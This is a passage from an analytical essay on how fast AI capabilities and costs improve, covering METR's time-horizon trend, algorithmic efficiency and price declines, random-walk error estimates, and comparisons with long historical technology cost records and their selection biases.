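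*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for leaving out gains that come only from using an existing algorithm with more computation. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of computation, the usual method would still report better algorithms every year, because the advantage of that one switch would keep growing with computation. Epoch counters that Gundlach and co-authors ran their experiments at very small scales and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to the size of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time). Better data may also account for much of the measured gain.

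Image recognition can be used to check the rates measured for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a log rate of 0.92 per year, with an interval of 0.33 to 2.08.

### The price of a fixed capability

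In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured what users pay for a given level of performance rather than what a model costs to train. They assembled what they describe as the largest dataset of prices for running benchmarks. For frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a log rate of 1.6 to 2.3.

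This fall has several causes. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can run, so that competition would drive prices close to cost. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a fall of about 3× a year, or 1.10 on the log scale, from better algorithms and data. Chips contribute perhaps another 0.26. Because log rates add, subtracting both from the total leaves roughly 0.25 to 0.95 for competition and everything else.

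*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more exact estimate of the algorithmic part, 3.22× a year at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The 90% interval is 1.54× to 6.75×. In natural logs, the rate is 1.17 and the interval is 0.43 to 1.91, which is almost exactly symmetric, as it would be for the slope of a fitted line. The 95% interval would be about 0.3 to 2.05.

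Any series of this kind is short, because companies have sold access to large language models only since about 2020. Under a random-walk model with typical volatility, the margin of error for a six-year record is about 80% of the rate. For the algorithmic part, this gives an interval of about 0.2 to 2.1, close to the published interval at the same confidence level.

Meanwhile, the price of running the best model has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because frontier models are larger and generate more text while they reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the algorithmic part of the price decline to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. If that is right, cheap models improve quickly partly because developers spend increasing amounts on expensive ones.

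### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the best-known measure of AI progress. Most of them work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. They ran AI models on the same tasks and, for each model, fitted a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success is its 50% time horizon. This was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025).

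Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date for the dozen or so frontier models of those six years. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This is a log rate of 1.22 per year, with an interval of 1.05 to 1.53.

METR computed the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws a random sample of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within each family, then of each model's attempts. It then recalculates every model's horizon and refits the line. The middle 95% of the slopes from 10,000 rounds form the interval. This procedure estimates how much the slope would change if METR had used different tasks of the same kind, but not if AI research had been luckier or unluckier, because every round uses the same models with the same release dates.

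The bootstrap handles errors shared between models well. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so the models' errors are highly correlated and much of the error cancels out of the slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals of GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. The correlation partly answers this complaint, because two models can have overlapping intervals even when one beats the other on nearly every sample of tasks.

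**The starting year.** In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from an expanded suite of 228 tasks. The doubling time now depended more strongly on where the line starts:

| Line starts in | Original tasks | New tasks | Log rate, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 1.29 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 1.93 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.84 |

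METR published no interval for the trend lines that start in 2024. Kwa and colleagues already had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025, which included only seven frontier models.

The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. They cut the estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the line from 2019 combines old and new estimates. A later fit, on data to April 2026, hardly changes the longer-run figures. From METR's results for 26 models, Poleg reports a doubling time of about 188 days overall and about 129 since 2023.

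In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (METR, 2026). The procedure had penalised steep curves, which flattened them slightly and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR's analyst then tried other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was just under 12 hours. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Marking every task under 15 minutes as a success reduced it to nine hours, even though this can only improve the model's record, because the curve no longer had to fit a few careless failures on easy tasks. But the analyst considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

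Errors of this size matter less in a long record. If the last model's horizon is 20% too high, the two-point rate is too high by 0.03 over seven years, but by 0.09 over two years. If the horizon is twice its true value, the rate is too high by 0.10 over seven years and by 0.35 over two.

METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the latest models. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people take on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even in 2025, according to the post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models'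 time horizons then fell. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main contributors to the original work wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### The time horizon as a random walk

METR's figures allow a rough recalculation that treats progress as a random walk. The table uses the January estimates for seven models that each set a record on release, with the original estimate for GPT-2.

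| Model | Released | Time horizon | Log gain since previous row | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 (March version) | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4.65 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 minutes | 2.81 | 2.16 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 minutes | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.57 | 1.84 |
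| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.40 | 1.35 |

The total gain is 9.17 in 6.78 years, so the drift is 1.35 a year and the doubling time is 187 days, close to METR's figure. Other record-setting models came out between these seven, but including them would not change the drift, which depends only on the first and last models.

The gaps between releases are uneven, so the volatility has to count each deviation relative to the length of its gap:

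K² = (1/5) · Σ (g − r·d)² / d

where g is the gain over a gap, d is the gap in years, r is the drift, and 5 is the number of gaps minus one. This gives a K of 0.91. The line and the curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted to other technologies predict 1.05 and 0.63 for a rate of 1.35, so the volatility of AI's time horizon is about what its speed would suggest.

The standard error is 0.91/√6.78, or 0.35. The Student t multiplier for six changes is 2.57, so the 95% interval for the drift is 0.46 to 2.25. The horizon's long-run doubling time could therefore be between 16 weeks and a year and a half. This interval is about four times as wide as METR's published one, and it does not account for autocorrelation.

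Some of the measured volatility is probably measurement error, since the jump in horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 took 51 days and both horizons are uncertain. Treating K as exactly 0.63 gives an interval of 0.88 to 1.83, which is still more than twice as wide as METR's.

The same calculation for the period since GPT-4 covers only 2.7 years and five changes. It gives a drift of 1.67, with an interval from 0.06 to 3.3. METR's bootstrap interval for its trend since 2023, 1.57 to 2.37, is well inside that range. The data since 2023 show that progress was fast, but they give little indication of whether the underlying rate is nearer 1 or 3.

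### Whether progress sped up

Choosing between METR's three starting years would be easier if it were clear that AI progress accelerated around 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested for an acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; the logarithm of METR's horizon; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

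Epoch fitted eight curves to each series, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted later points, then added one observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. To test the ranking, it dropped observations one at a time or in blocks and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

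On three of the four measures, progress sped up relative to a single line fitted to the data since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best overall, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate. Epoch also describes its stability check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

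Testing predictions on unseen data is better than noticing that a curve bends. But all eight of Epoch's candidates are smooth functions of time, so the test leaves out random walks. A random walk can drift above its old line for two years without any change in its underlying rate, and a steeper line fitted to those years would predict the next few months better than a single line through the whole record. The three measures also overlap, since all concentrate on programming and mathematics.

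The seven-model table gives a sense of how large such a drift could be. The horizon grew at 0.99 a year from GPT-2 to the November version of GPT-4, and at 2.19 a year from there to Claude Opus 4.5. With a K of 0.91, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.76, so the gap of 1.20 is about 1.6 standard errors. That isn't enough to rule out a constant drift, particularly since the break was chosen from the same data. The calculation does favour a constant drift somewhat, because a real speed-up would have inflated K.

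Ho and colleagues built a detector that flags an acceleration when the slope of the capability trend at least doubles. On real data, it found a break in April 2024 and a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards, just under the threshold. On artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The case for a real acceleration is stronger than the false-alarm rate alone would imply, because the suspected break coincides with a known change in how developers train models. Still, a rate of 2.84 depends on the acceleration being real and lasting.

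### Which of these rates share a unit with the historical data

Most of the historical series track cost per unit of output or performance per dollar. Some AI measures do too, but the fastest-growing ones don't.

| AI series | Unit | Log rate | Published interval | What the interval assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | FLOP per dollar | 0.26 | none | |
| Training efficiency (2025) | FLOP for a fixed capability | 1.77 | 0 to 3.9 | independent errors around a line, with k from three model families |
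| Price of a fixed score | dollars | 1.6 to 2.3 | none | |
| Price, algorithmic part | dollars, after adjusting for hardware | 1.17 | 0.43 to 1.91 (90%) | symmetric on the log scale |
| Time horizon since 2019 | minutes of human work | 1.29 | 1.14 to 1.56 (original tasks) | only the choice of tasks and attempts varies |
| Time horizon since 2023 | minutes of human work | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.37 | only the choice of tasks and attempts varies |
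| Time horizon since 2024 | minutes of human work | 2.84 | none | |

FLOP per dollar is the kind of quantity Nordhaus tracked for computing. The price of a fixed score is close to the Santa Fe collection's cost per unit, since the product stays the same while its price falls. Training efficiency measures physical input per unit of output, like the fuel an engine burns for a given amount of work, so it is comparable if capability stays fixed.

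Task length and benchmark scores measure capability itself, which has no natural scale, so their rates of improvement depend on the choice of unit. If a quantity improves at a log rate of r, its square improves at 2r and its square root at r/2. For the same screens, dots per inch improve half as fast as dots per square inch.

Capability scores also have an arbitrary zero. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, where zero is the difficulty of one benchmark, GPT-5 scores at least a third higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Epoch's current rescaled version, the two score 150 and 130, a difference of 15%. Because these percentages depend on where zero is set, they aren't meaningful, and neither is a log rate for the index.

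Time horizon avoids that problem, because zero minutes is a true zero and twenty minutes is twice ten. But doubling the horizon may not double capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 720. If horizon were proportional to capability, the gain between these two successive versions would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Ho and colleagues found that a capability score rising linearly by 0.55 a year corresponds to a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. The exponential growth in horizon could therefore come partly from how steeply the time people need for a task rises with its difficulty.

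There are some good arguments for using the time horizon. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of a task has an economic meaning that a test score lacks. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, so the growth rate barely changes with the required reliability. The human times may be too long, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix the same software issues, but if they were all too long by the same factor, the growth rate would not change.

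Errors in human times change the measured rate when they vary with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with annotators' estimates of how long each should take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the early models look worse and the trend steeper. The difference in how human times were measured may by itself have doubled the log rate.

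Measuring AI's progress by price depends much less on a capability scale, because researchers only have to decide whether a model reaches a given score and then track the price of reaching it. This is the best reason to prefer prices when comparing AI with solar panels or transistors, but it holds only if models that reach the same score are equally useful. Developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, so a cheap model that matches last year's best on a test may do worse on work that the test leaves out. In that case, part of the fall in price comes from a worse product.

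## Comparing ten years with a century

Suppose that researchers knew the cost of two technologies exactly, one for the last ten years and the other for the last hundred. The two improvement rates would still be different kinds of number, because the hundred-year rate is an average over ten decades:

r₁₀₀ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 10

A technology's century rate is the average of its ten decade rates. A technology that improves at 0.50 a year for two decades and not at all for the other eight has a century rate of 0.10, the same as one that improves at 0.10 a year in every decade. Because it is an average, the century rate can't exceed the rate in the best decade. Ranking AI's ten years against another technology's hundred therefore compares one decade with an average that may include several bad ones.

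Computing's rank depends on the period measured. Nordhaus's computing record averages 0.17 a year because it combines a slow century before the Second World War with a post-war rate of about 0.45. Only a decade that spanned the break could have had a rate near 0.17. In Farmer and Lafond's list, computing would rank sixth at 0.17, but at 0.45 it would tie for fourth with computer working memory (DRAM).

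### Short records at both ends of a ranking

Noise widens the gap between short and long records. If a technology's cost follows a random walk with no drift and a volatility K of 0.1, the standard error of its measured rate over T years is K/√T. The typical measured rate is therefore about 0.03 a year over 10 years and 0.01 over 80, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Over ten years, the technology could easily appear to be improving or getting worse by 3% a year when its cost has no underlying trend.

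Suppose 100 such technologies, all with the same drift and volatility, are ranked on one list, and 50 have ten-year records while 50 have eighty-year records. On average, the short records take between nine and ten of the top ten places and between nine and ten of the bottom ten. The long records take about 15 of the middle 20 places.

Real technologies do have different drifts, which weakens the effect. The variances add:

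(spread of measured rates)² = (spread of true drifts)² + K²/T

If the drifts of a group of slow technologies have a standard deviation of 0.03 and K is 0.1, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.044 over ten years and 0.032 over eighty, so the ten-year rates are spread over a third more widely. Among very fast technologies the true drifts lie further apart, so noise mostly swaps technologies that are adjacent in the ranking. In Farmer and Lafond's table, the highest rate (DNA sequencing) comes from 13 observations and the lowest (nuclear electricity) from 20. This fits the pattern of short records producing extreme rates, but it is weak evidence because most records in the table are short.

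### The same pattern in evolutionary biology

Biologists have the same problem when they measure how fast a trait, such as the length of a bone, evolves. They often use the darwin, a change by a factor of e (about 2.7) per million years, which is a log rate like the ones in this comparison. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported in 1983 that evolution looks faster when measured over shorter intervals. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work and finds the same pattern in changes to DNA, changes to traits and the formation of new species.

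One explanation is that evolution is speeding up and people happen to be measuring it at its fastest. Harmon and colleagues doubt this, because short intervals in the fossil record give high rates however long ago they were. They attribute the pattern to errors in estimating rates and to models that describe the process badly.

How steeply the measured rate falls with the length of the interval, T, gives a clue to the cause:

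| Source of the measured change | Size of the measured rate | Slope on a log-log plot |
|---|---|---|
| A steady trend | the same at every T | 0 |
| A random walk without drift | proportional to 1/√T | −0.5 |
| An error of fixed size, or change unrelated to elapsed time | proportional to 1/T | −1 |

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) measured this slope for human technologies. Perreault collected 573 rates from the archaeological literature, for dimensions such as the width of projectile points, the thickness of pottery and the diameter of clay pipe stems, and compared them with 503 rates for animals. The slope was about −0.6 for the technologies and −0.79 for the animals. At a slope of −0.6, the typical rate over ten years is four times the typical rate over a hundred. An artefact's dimensions changed by about 2.2% over one year but by only 42% over a thousand years.

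However, Perreault's slope would be a bad correction factor for transistors or AI. He counted increases and decreases alike, and a projectile point that becomes wider has not necessarily improved. Modern technologies mostly change in one direction, so their rates should fall much less as the interval lengthens. His data most closely resemble the slow technologies, whose drift is small compared with their volatility.

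Measurement error may account for much of the biological pattern. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, split the measured rate into three parts:

rate = h/t + m·t + b

In this equation, t is the length of the interval, b is a constant rate, m lets the rate rise or fall steadily with t, and h/t is the contribution of an error that doesn't grow with time. Across five biological datasets, h/t dominated at short intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu then randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the intervals, which destroys any real link between change and time. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, the model explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates, and a model fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6%.

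Technology rates, including those for METR's time horizon, are also calculated by dividing improvement by time. If the last point looks twice as good as it is, the error adds 0.07 to a ten-year rate but only 0.007 to a century rate. An error of 0.07 is more than half the rate of polyester fibre, the sixth-fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's table.

### Comparing equal windows

One remedy is to compare AI's decade with other decades. A researcher calculates the rate for every ten-year window in a long record, using the window's first and last values, and sees where AI's rate falls among them. Each window is then as exposed to noise as AI's record and as likely to fall in a fast spell or a plateau. For METR's time horizon, which has less than seven years of data, the windows should be seven years long.

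The record for the most intense artificial light shows what the method can reveal. It appears in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a study by a research group that works on forecasting AI. The record stood still for 17 years from 1943. Lasers then raised it by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years to 1976, after which it stood still for another 19 years. Ten orders of magnitude is 23.0 on the natural log scale, which makes 1.44 a year over the 16 years. There are 43 ten-year windows between 1943 and 1995. If the gain came evenly over the 16 years, their rates are:

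| Period | Log rate |
|---|---|
| Fastest ten-year window (starting between 1960 and 1966) | 1.44 |
| Median window | 0.29 |
| Slowest window (18 of the 43) | 0 |
| All 52 years | 0.44 |

The gain probably didn't come evenly, but that hardly affects the top of the range. Two ten-year windows can cover the 16 years, so at least one of them must contain half or more of the gain, and none can contain more than all of it. The fastest window's rate is therefore between 1.15 and 2.30, however the gain was spread.

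AI's time horizon, at 1.29 since 2019, has improved almost three times as fast as light intensity did over 52 years. But it is slower than the laser's 16-year average, and the laser kept up its pace for more than twice as long as METR's record has lasted. Light intensity is an unusual case, since AI Impacts took the series from its own investigation of sudden jumps in technology, but it shows that a rate like AI's can last for 16 years and then drop to zero.

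The land speed record changed less dramatically, but its measured rate of improvement also depends heavily on the decade chosen. AI Impacts dates its plateaus to 1909–1921, 1939–1963 and 1970–1997, in a series that begins in 1898. Of the 90 ten-year windows in the series, 36 lie entirely within a plateau, 11 lie entirely within a period of progress, and 43 contain some of each. Someone who started measuring in 1921 would have seen 18 years of progress, while someone who started in 1970 would have seen none until 1997.

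For a technology with a constant drift, windows differ only through noise. The rate in any one decade has a standard deviation of K/√10. Among three successive decades, the fastest lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the drift and the slowest lies 0.85 below it. Farmer and Lafond's figures for three technologies with records of more than thirty years give:

| Technology | Rate over the full record | Expected slowest of three decades | Expected fastest of three decades |
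|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

These figures are predicted for a steady process, not measured from actual windows. If they are right, comparing windows of equal length makes little difference to AI's rank among these technologies. The time horizon's 1.29 is far above DRAM's likely best decade, and the 0.26 for AI chips, measured in FLOP per dollar, is below DRAM's expected worst. The windows that could rank above AI come from technologies like the laser, whose rates changed a great deal.

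Pooling all the windows from a collection would create a new imbalance, because longer records supply more windows. If none of the records in Farmer and Lafond's table has gaps, 58 of the 66 are long enough to contain a ten-year window, and together they contain 602. Milk supplies 69 of these, almost as many as the 71 from the five fast technologies combined. A single AI decade could beat most of the 602 largely because AI improves faster than milk, magnesium and aluminium. A fairer method is to calculate the share of each technology's windows that AI beats, then average those shares so that every technology counts equally. Overlapping windows also reuse the same data. DRAM's 37 yearly observations give 27 windows, but at most three that don't overlap.

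Researchers could also match technologies by age, comparing AI's early years with the early years of other technologies. Solar panels show why this might matter. Their price fell at 0.136 a year from 1956 to 2013 and at about 0.10 after 1980, so it must have fallen at about 0.18 before 1980. Solar would therefore rank higher on its early record than on its later one. But Woo and Magee found no systematic difference between early and later rates across their 18 products, so a general correction for age has little support.

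### The evidence that rates last

Using windows of equal length matters less if each technology keeps roughly the same drift, since a ten-year rate and a century rate then estimate the same number. In the largest test of this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates and checked them against what happened next, a method called hindcasting. For each of their 53 improving technologies, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

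If the drift is constant and each year's shock is independent, the expected squared error of a forecast, in units of the estimated volatility squared, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term τ comes from shocks that arrive after the forecast, and no amount of past data can reduce it. The term τ²/m comes from getting the drift wrong. The fraction in front allows for having estimated the volatility from the same few changes.

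If the drift is constant, using more history should reduce the errors a lot. Twenty years ahead, the formula gives 200 when m is 5 and 52 when m is 16. If the drift kept changing, older data would be misleading, and the errors would stop falling or grow as m increased. Farmer and Lafond tried values of m up to 16, with an allowance for autocorrelation, and the errors fell roughly as a constant drift predicts. When they extended m to 35, the results were qualitatively the same, but only five technologies had enough data. Going by the record lengths in their table, these were transistors, DRAM, milk, magnesium and aluminium.

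The number of forecasts makes this test look stronger than it is for fast technologies. Long records supply many more forecasts than short ones, and milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391, about one in five. The five fast technologies supply 1,041, but 880 of those come from transistors and DRAM. DNA sequencing and laser diodes, which have short records like AI's, supply 28 each. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively, so the overall finding doesn't depend on milk. Still, the evidence that a fast rate lasts for decades comes mainly from two closely related silicon technologies.

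Magee's group at MIT reached a similar conclusion about constancy from the literature on S-curves. An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. Singh and colleagues argue that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but that the shape disappears in longer records. They point out that Clayton Christensen, whose work on disk drives helped to popularise S-curves, found that the flattening of individual components was specific to particular firms. Rebecca Henderson found that an apparent limit in optical photolithography, which prints circuits onto chips, did not last.

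Part of this disagreement is about what counts as one technology. Singh and colleagues track the best performance in a whole domain, so their curve continues when a new product generation overtakes one that has stalled. Someone who tracks only the stalled generation sees a plateau. For AI, a researcher could track one kind of model, such as those that answer without reasoning at length, or the best model of any kind. The trend for the best model may continue after the trend for one kind has flattened, but only if developers find a replacement in time.

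If rates of improvement persist, AI's measured rate is an estimate of its long-run rate, with the usual margin of error for a short record. Ranking AI on a decade of data against another technology on a century of data would then be reasonable, as long as the ranking showed AI's wider margin of error.

### The evidence that rates change

In the same hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond could not reject the hypothesis that their forecasts were right on average up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. The evidence for this slowdown is thin, because only 20 of the 53 technologies have records long enough to test a forecast of 12 years or more. It is still worrying, because Farmer and Lafond had already removed technologies without a significant improvement over their full record. This excludes some technologies that started well and then stalled, which should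 make forecasts for the rest look too pessimistic rather than too optimistic.

This bias casts little doubt on the rate of AI progress measured over the last seven or ten years, but it is a reason to expect somewhat slower progress than that rate would imply if extended to 2040.

AI Impacts found much larger departures from constant rates. Its study covers eleven series, including tractor fuel efficiency, the height of structures, bridge spans and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. Jeffrey Heninger, the main author, identified 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. The shortest plateau lasted five years. The longest, in the highest altitude people had reached, had lasted 53 years and was still continuing in 2023. Particle accelerator energy was the only series that never stopped improving, although it slowed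 for two long stretches.

Random variation around a steady exponential trend is unlikely to explain plateaus this long, unless these series are far more volatile than costs are. If a technology has a constant drift and its volatility is 0.76 times that drift, as is typical in Farmer and Lafond's data, a decade without net progress would fall about four standard errors below the trend, or about three with their higher estimate of autocorrelation. A 21-year plateau would be even less likely.

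But Heninger identified the plateaus by looking at the graphs, without a statistical test, and many of his series are a different kind of measure from the costs in the Santa Fe collection. The record for the tallest structure, for example, rises only when somebody pays for a taller one. Several plateaus also occur during the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Heninger also suggests physical limits, the exhaustion of a basic design, changes in the price of inputs, and regulation as causes. These could affect costs too, but a cost can fall a little every year without anyone attempting a record.

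This difference matters for AI, which has measures of both types. The price of a fixed benchmark score is a cost, so Farmer and Lafond's evidence applies to it fairly directly. METR's time horizon is more like the land speed record, because it tracks the best model available and advances when a developer releases a better one. Evidence about plateaus in records therefore applies more strongly to the time horizon, which is the measure with the higher rate of improvement.

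The study's averages give a rough estimate of how much plateaus could lower a long-run rate. Its 23 periods of progress averaged 20 years, or 460 years in total, and its 18 plateaus averaged 21 years, or 378 in total, so these technologies were improving about 55% of the time. If the time horizon behaved in the same way, and its rate of 1.29 came entirely from a period of progress, its long-run rate would be about 0.71. That is still faster than every technology in Farmer and Lafond's table except DNA sequencing. The discount makes sense only in a comparison with records long enough to contain plateaus. Applying it to AI but not to DNA sequencing, whose 13 observations may also come from a period of progress, would bias the comparison against AI.

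The averages also give some idea of how long AI's progress might continue. If periods of progress ended at random after an average of 20 years, one that had already lasted ten years would have a 61% chance (e^(−10/20)) of lasting another ten. The real periods ranged from 5 to 78 years, so this estimate is very rough.

Rates of improvement can also rise, as they did in computing after the Second World War. Someone who measured computing in the 1920s would have had no reason to expect its rate to rise about twentyfold. Because of such evidence, Farmer and Lafond note that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. On this view, AI's decade could understate its long-run rate as easily as overstate it, and the century averages for other technologies understate how fast they improved in their later years. It would then be natural to compare AI's last ten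 years with the last ten years of the other technologies. Farmer and Lafond's data don't allow this, because their chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

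## Which technologies get into the datasets

A technology has a cost series only if someone recorded its cost year after year and a researcher later found the figures. Accidents determine which technologies meet these conditions, and also how long their series run. Farmer and Lafond's chemical series, for example, end when they do because of when one consulting book was published. If the technologies in the datasets improve at different speeds from those left out, every ranking based on the datasets is biased.

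Let p be the chance that a technology gets into a dataset, and suppose that p varies with the improvement rate, r. The average rate in the dataset then differs from the average over all technologies by

bias = Cov(r, p) / average p

The covariance, Cov(r, p), is positive when faster technologies are more likely to get into the dataset and negative when they are less likely. Suppose one technology in ten improves at 0.50 a year and the other nine at 0.05, so the true average is 0.095. If the fast ones have a 10% chance of getting in and the slow ones 5%, the average in the dataset is 0.132. If all of them have the same chance, there is no bias, even if the dataset holds few technologies.

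A technology enters a dataset only if it lasts, someone records it in a constant unit, and an analyst keeps the series. Survivorship bias in the strict sense comes from the first condition. The other two can distort a ranking in the same way, and they are hard to separate from the first because nobody has time to build up a record of a product that disappears after four years.

### Lasting, recording and keeping

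Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, with no missing years. Otherwise they took whatever was available in research articles, government reports and market research. A product sold for only eight years could not qualify, however fast it improved. People who rank AI against this collection are adding a case that the same rules would have excluded, because METR's time horizon and language model prices both cover less than ten years and neither comes with a matching record of production.

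Farmer and Lafond also chose their series mainly by availability, but were less strict about length. Five of their 66 series have fewer than ten yearly observations, and the shortest, for the sweetener sorbitol, has eight.

There are signs in the production figures that a technology had to last to be included. Nagy and colleagues tested a theory that costs fall because of economies of scale, and remarked that cases of shrinking production would have made a better test. Their database had few such cases, since annual production rarely fell by much. Products do go out of use, so the database probably covers most of its technologies during their growing years and misses many that shrank.

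Performance is harder to record for some technologies than others. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine. None of the six industry labels in Farmer and Lafond's table covers software, the field closest to AI. The production requirement also excludes technologies still in the laboratory, some of which improve quickly. Farmer and Lafond cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee on technologies that improved fast before production took off.

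Requiring a constant unit may exclude fast-improving technologies in particular, because a product that improves a hundredfold often becomes a different product that the old unit no longer fits. Nobody has measured how many series the datasets have lost this way, and researchers apply the rule loosely. Farmer and Lafond say that if they had dropped every series with a questionable unit, they would have had little data left.

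Keeping is the analyst's own decision, and it is the best documented of the three. When Farmer and Lafond had two series for the same technology, they kept one on the basis of data quality and length, which favours long records. The one-sided test that removed 13 technologies works at the 10% level. With n yearly changes and a known volatility K, a series passes only if

measured rate > 1.28 × K / √n

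A technology with a short record needs a higher measured rate of improvement to get into a dataset. For example, if a technology has a true drift of 0.03 a year and a volatility of 0.1, its measured rate over ten yearly changes has to exceed 0.041. This happens 37% of the time, and the measured rate in those cases averages 0.062, about twice the true rate. With forty yearly changes, the technology gets in 73% of the time, and its measured rate in those cases averages 0.037.

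The test removes noisy technologies along with slow ones. Brazilian ethanol narrowly failed, although its cost fell at about 0.05 a year over 25 observations. Carbon black, a pigment and filler, improved at only 0.01 over nine observations but passed because its cost fluctuated very little. Farmer and Lafond had a good reason to use the test, since they wanted to forecast technologies that were improving, but that reason doesn't justify leaving the other 13 out of a ranking of AI.

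A footnote describes their largest omission. In work with other collaborators, they examined oil, coal, gas and more than a hundred minerals, and found that every price changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. Each mineral's average rate of change is therefore below ln(10)/100, or about 0.023 a year. Few minerals appear in the table of 66.

Nagy and colleagues argue that pooling many independent datasets helps make the biases random rather than systematic. This works for errors that affect one series at a time, such as a bad price estimate for a single year, but not for a rule that biases every series in the same direction, such as "ten unbroken years". Farmer and Lafond's check has the same limit. They removed about half of their 53 improving technologies at random, 10,000 times, and their forecast errors still grew in the same pattern. Their results therefore don't depend on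 which recorded technologies they used, but random removal can't show what the unrecorded ones would have done.

### Why survivors look faster than they are

Studies of investment returns use the securities that lasted long enough to have a record, so financial economists worked out the mathematics of survival. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) showed that this condition alone gives the more volatile survivors higher average returns, even if volatility earned investors no extra return across all securities.

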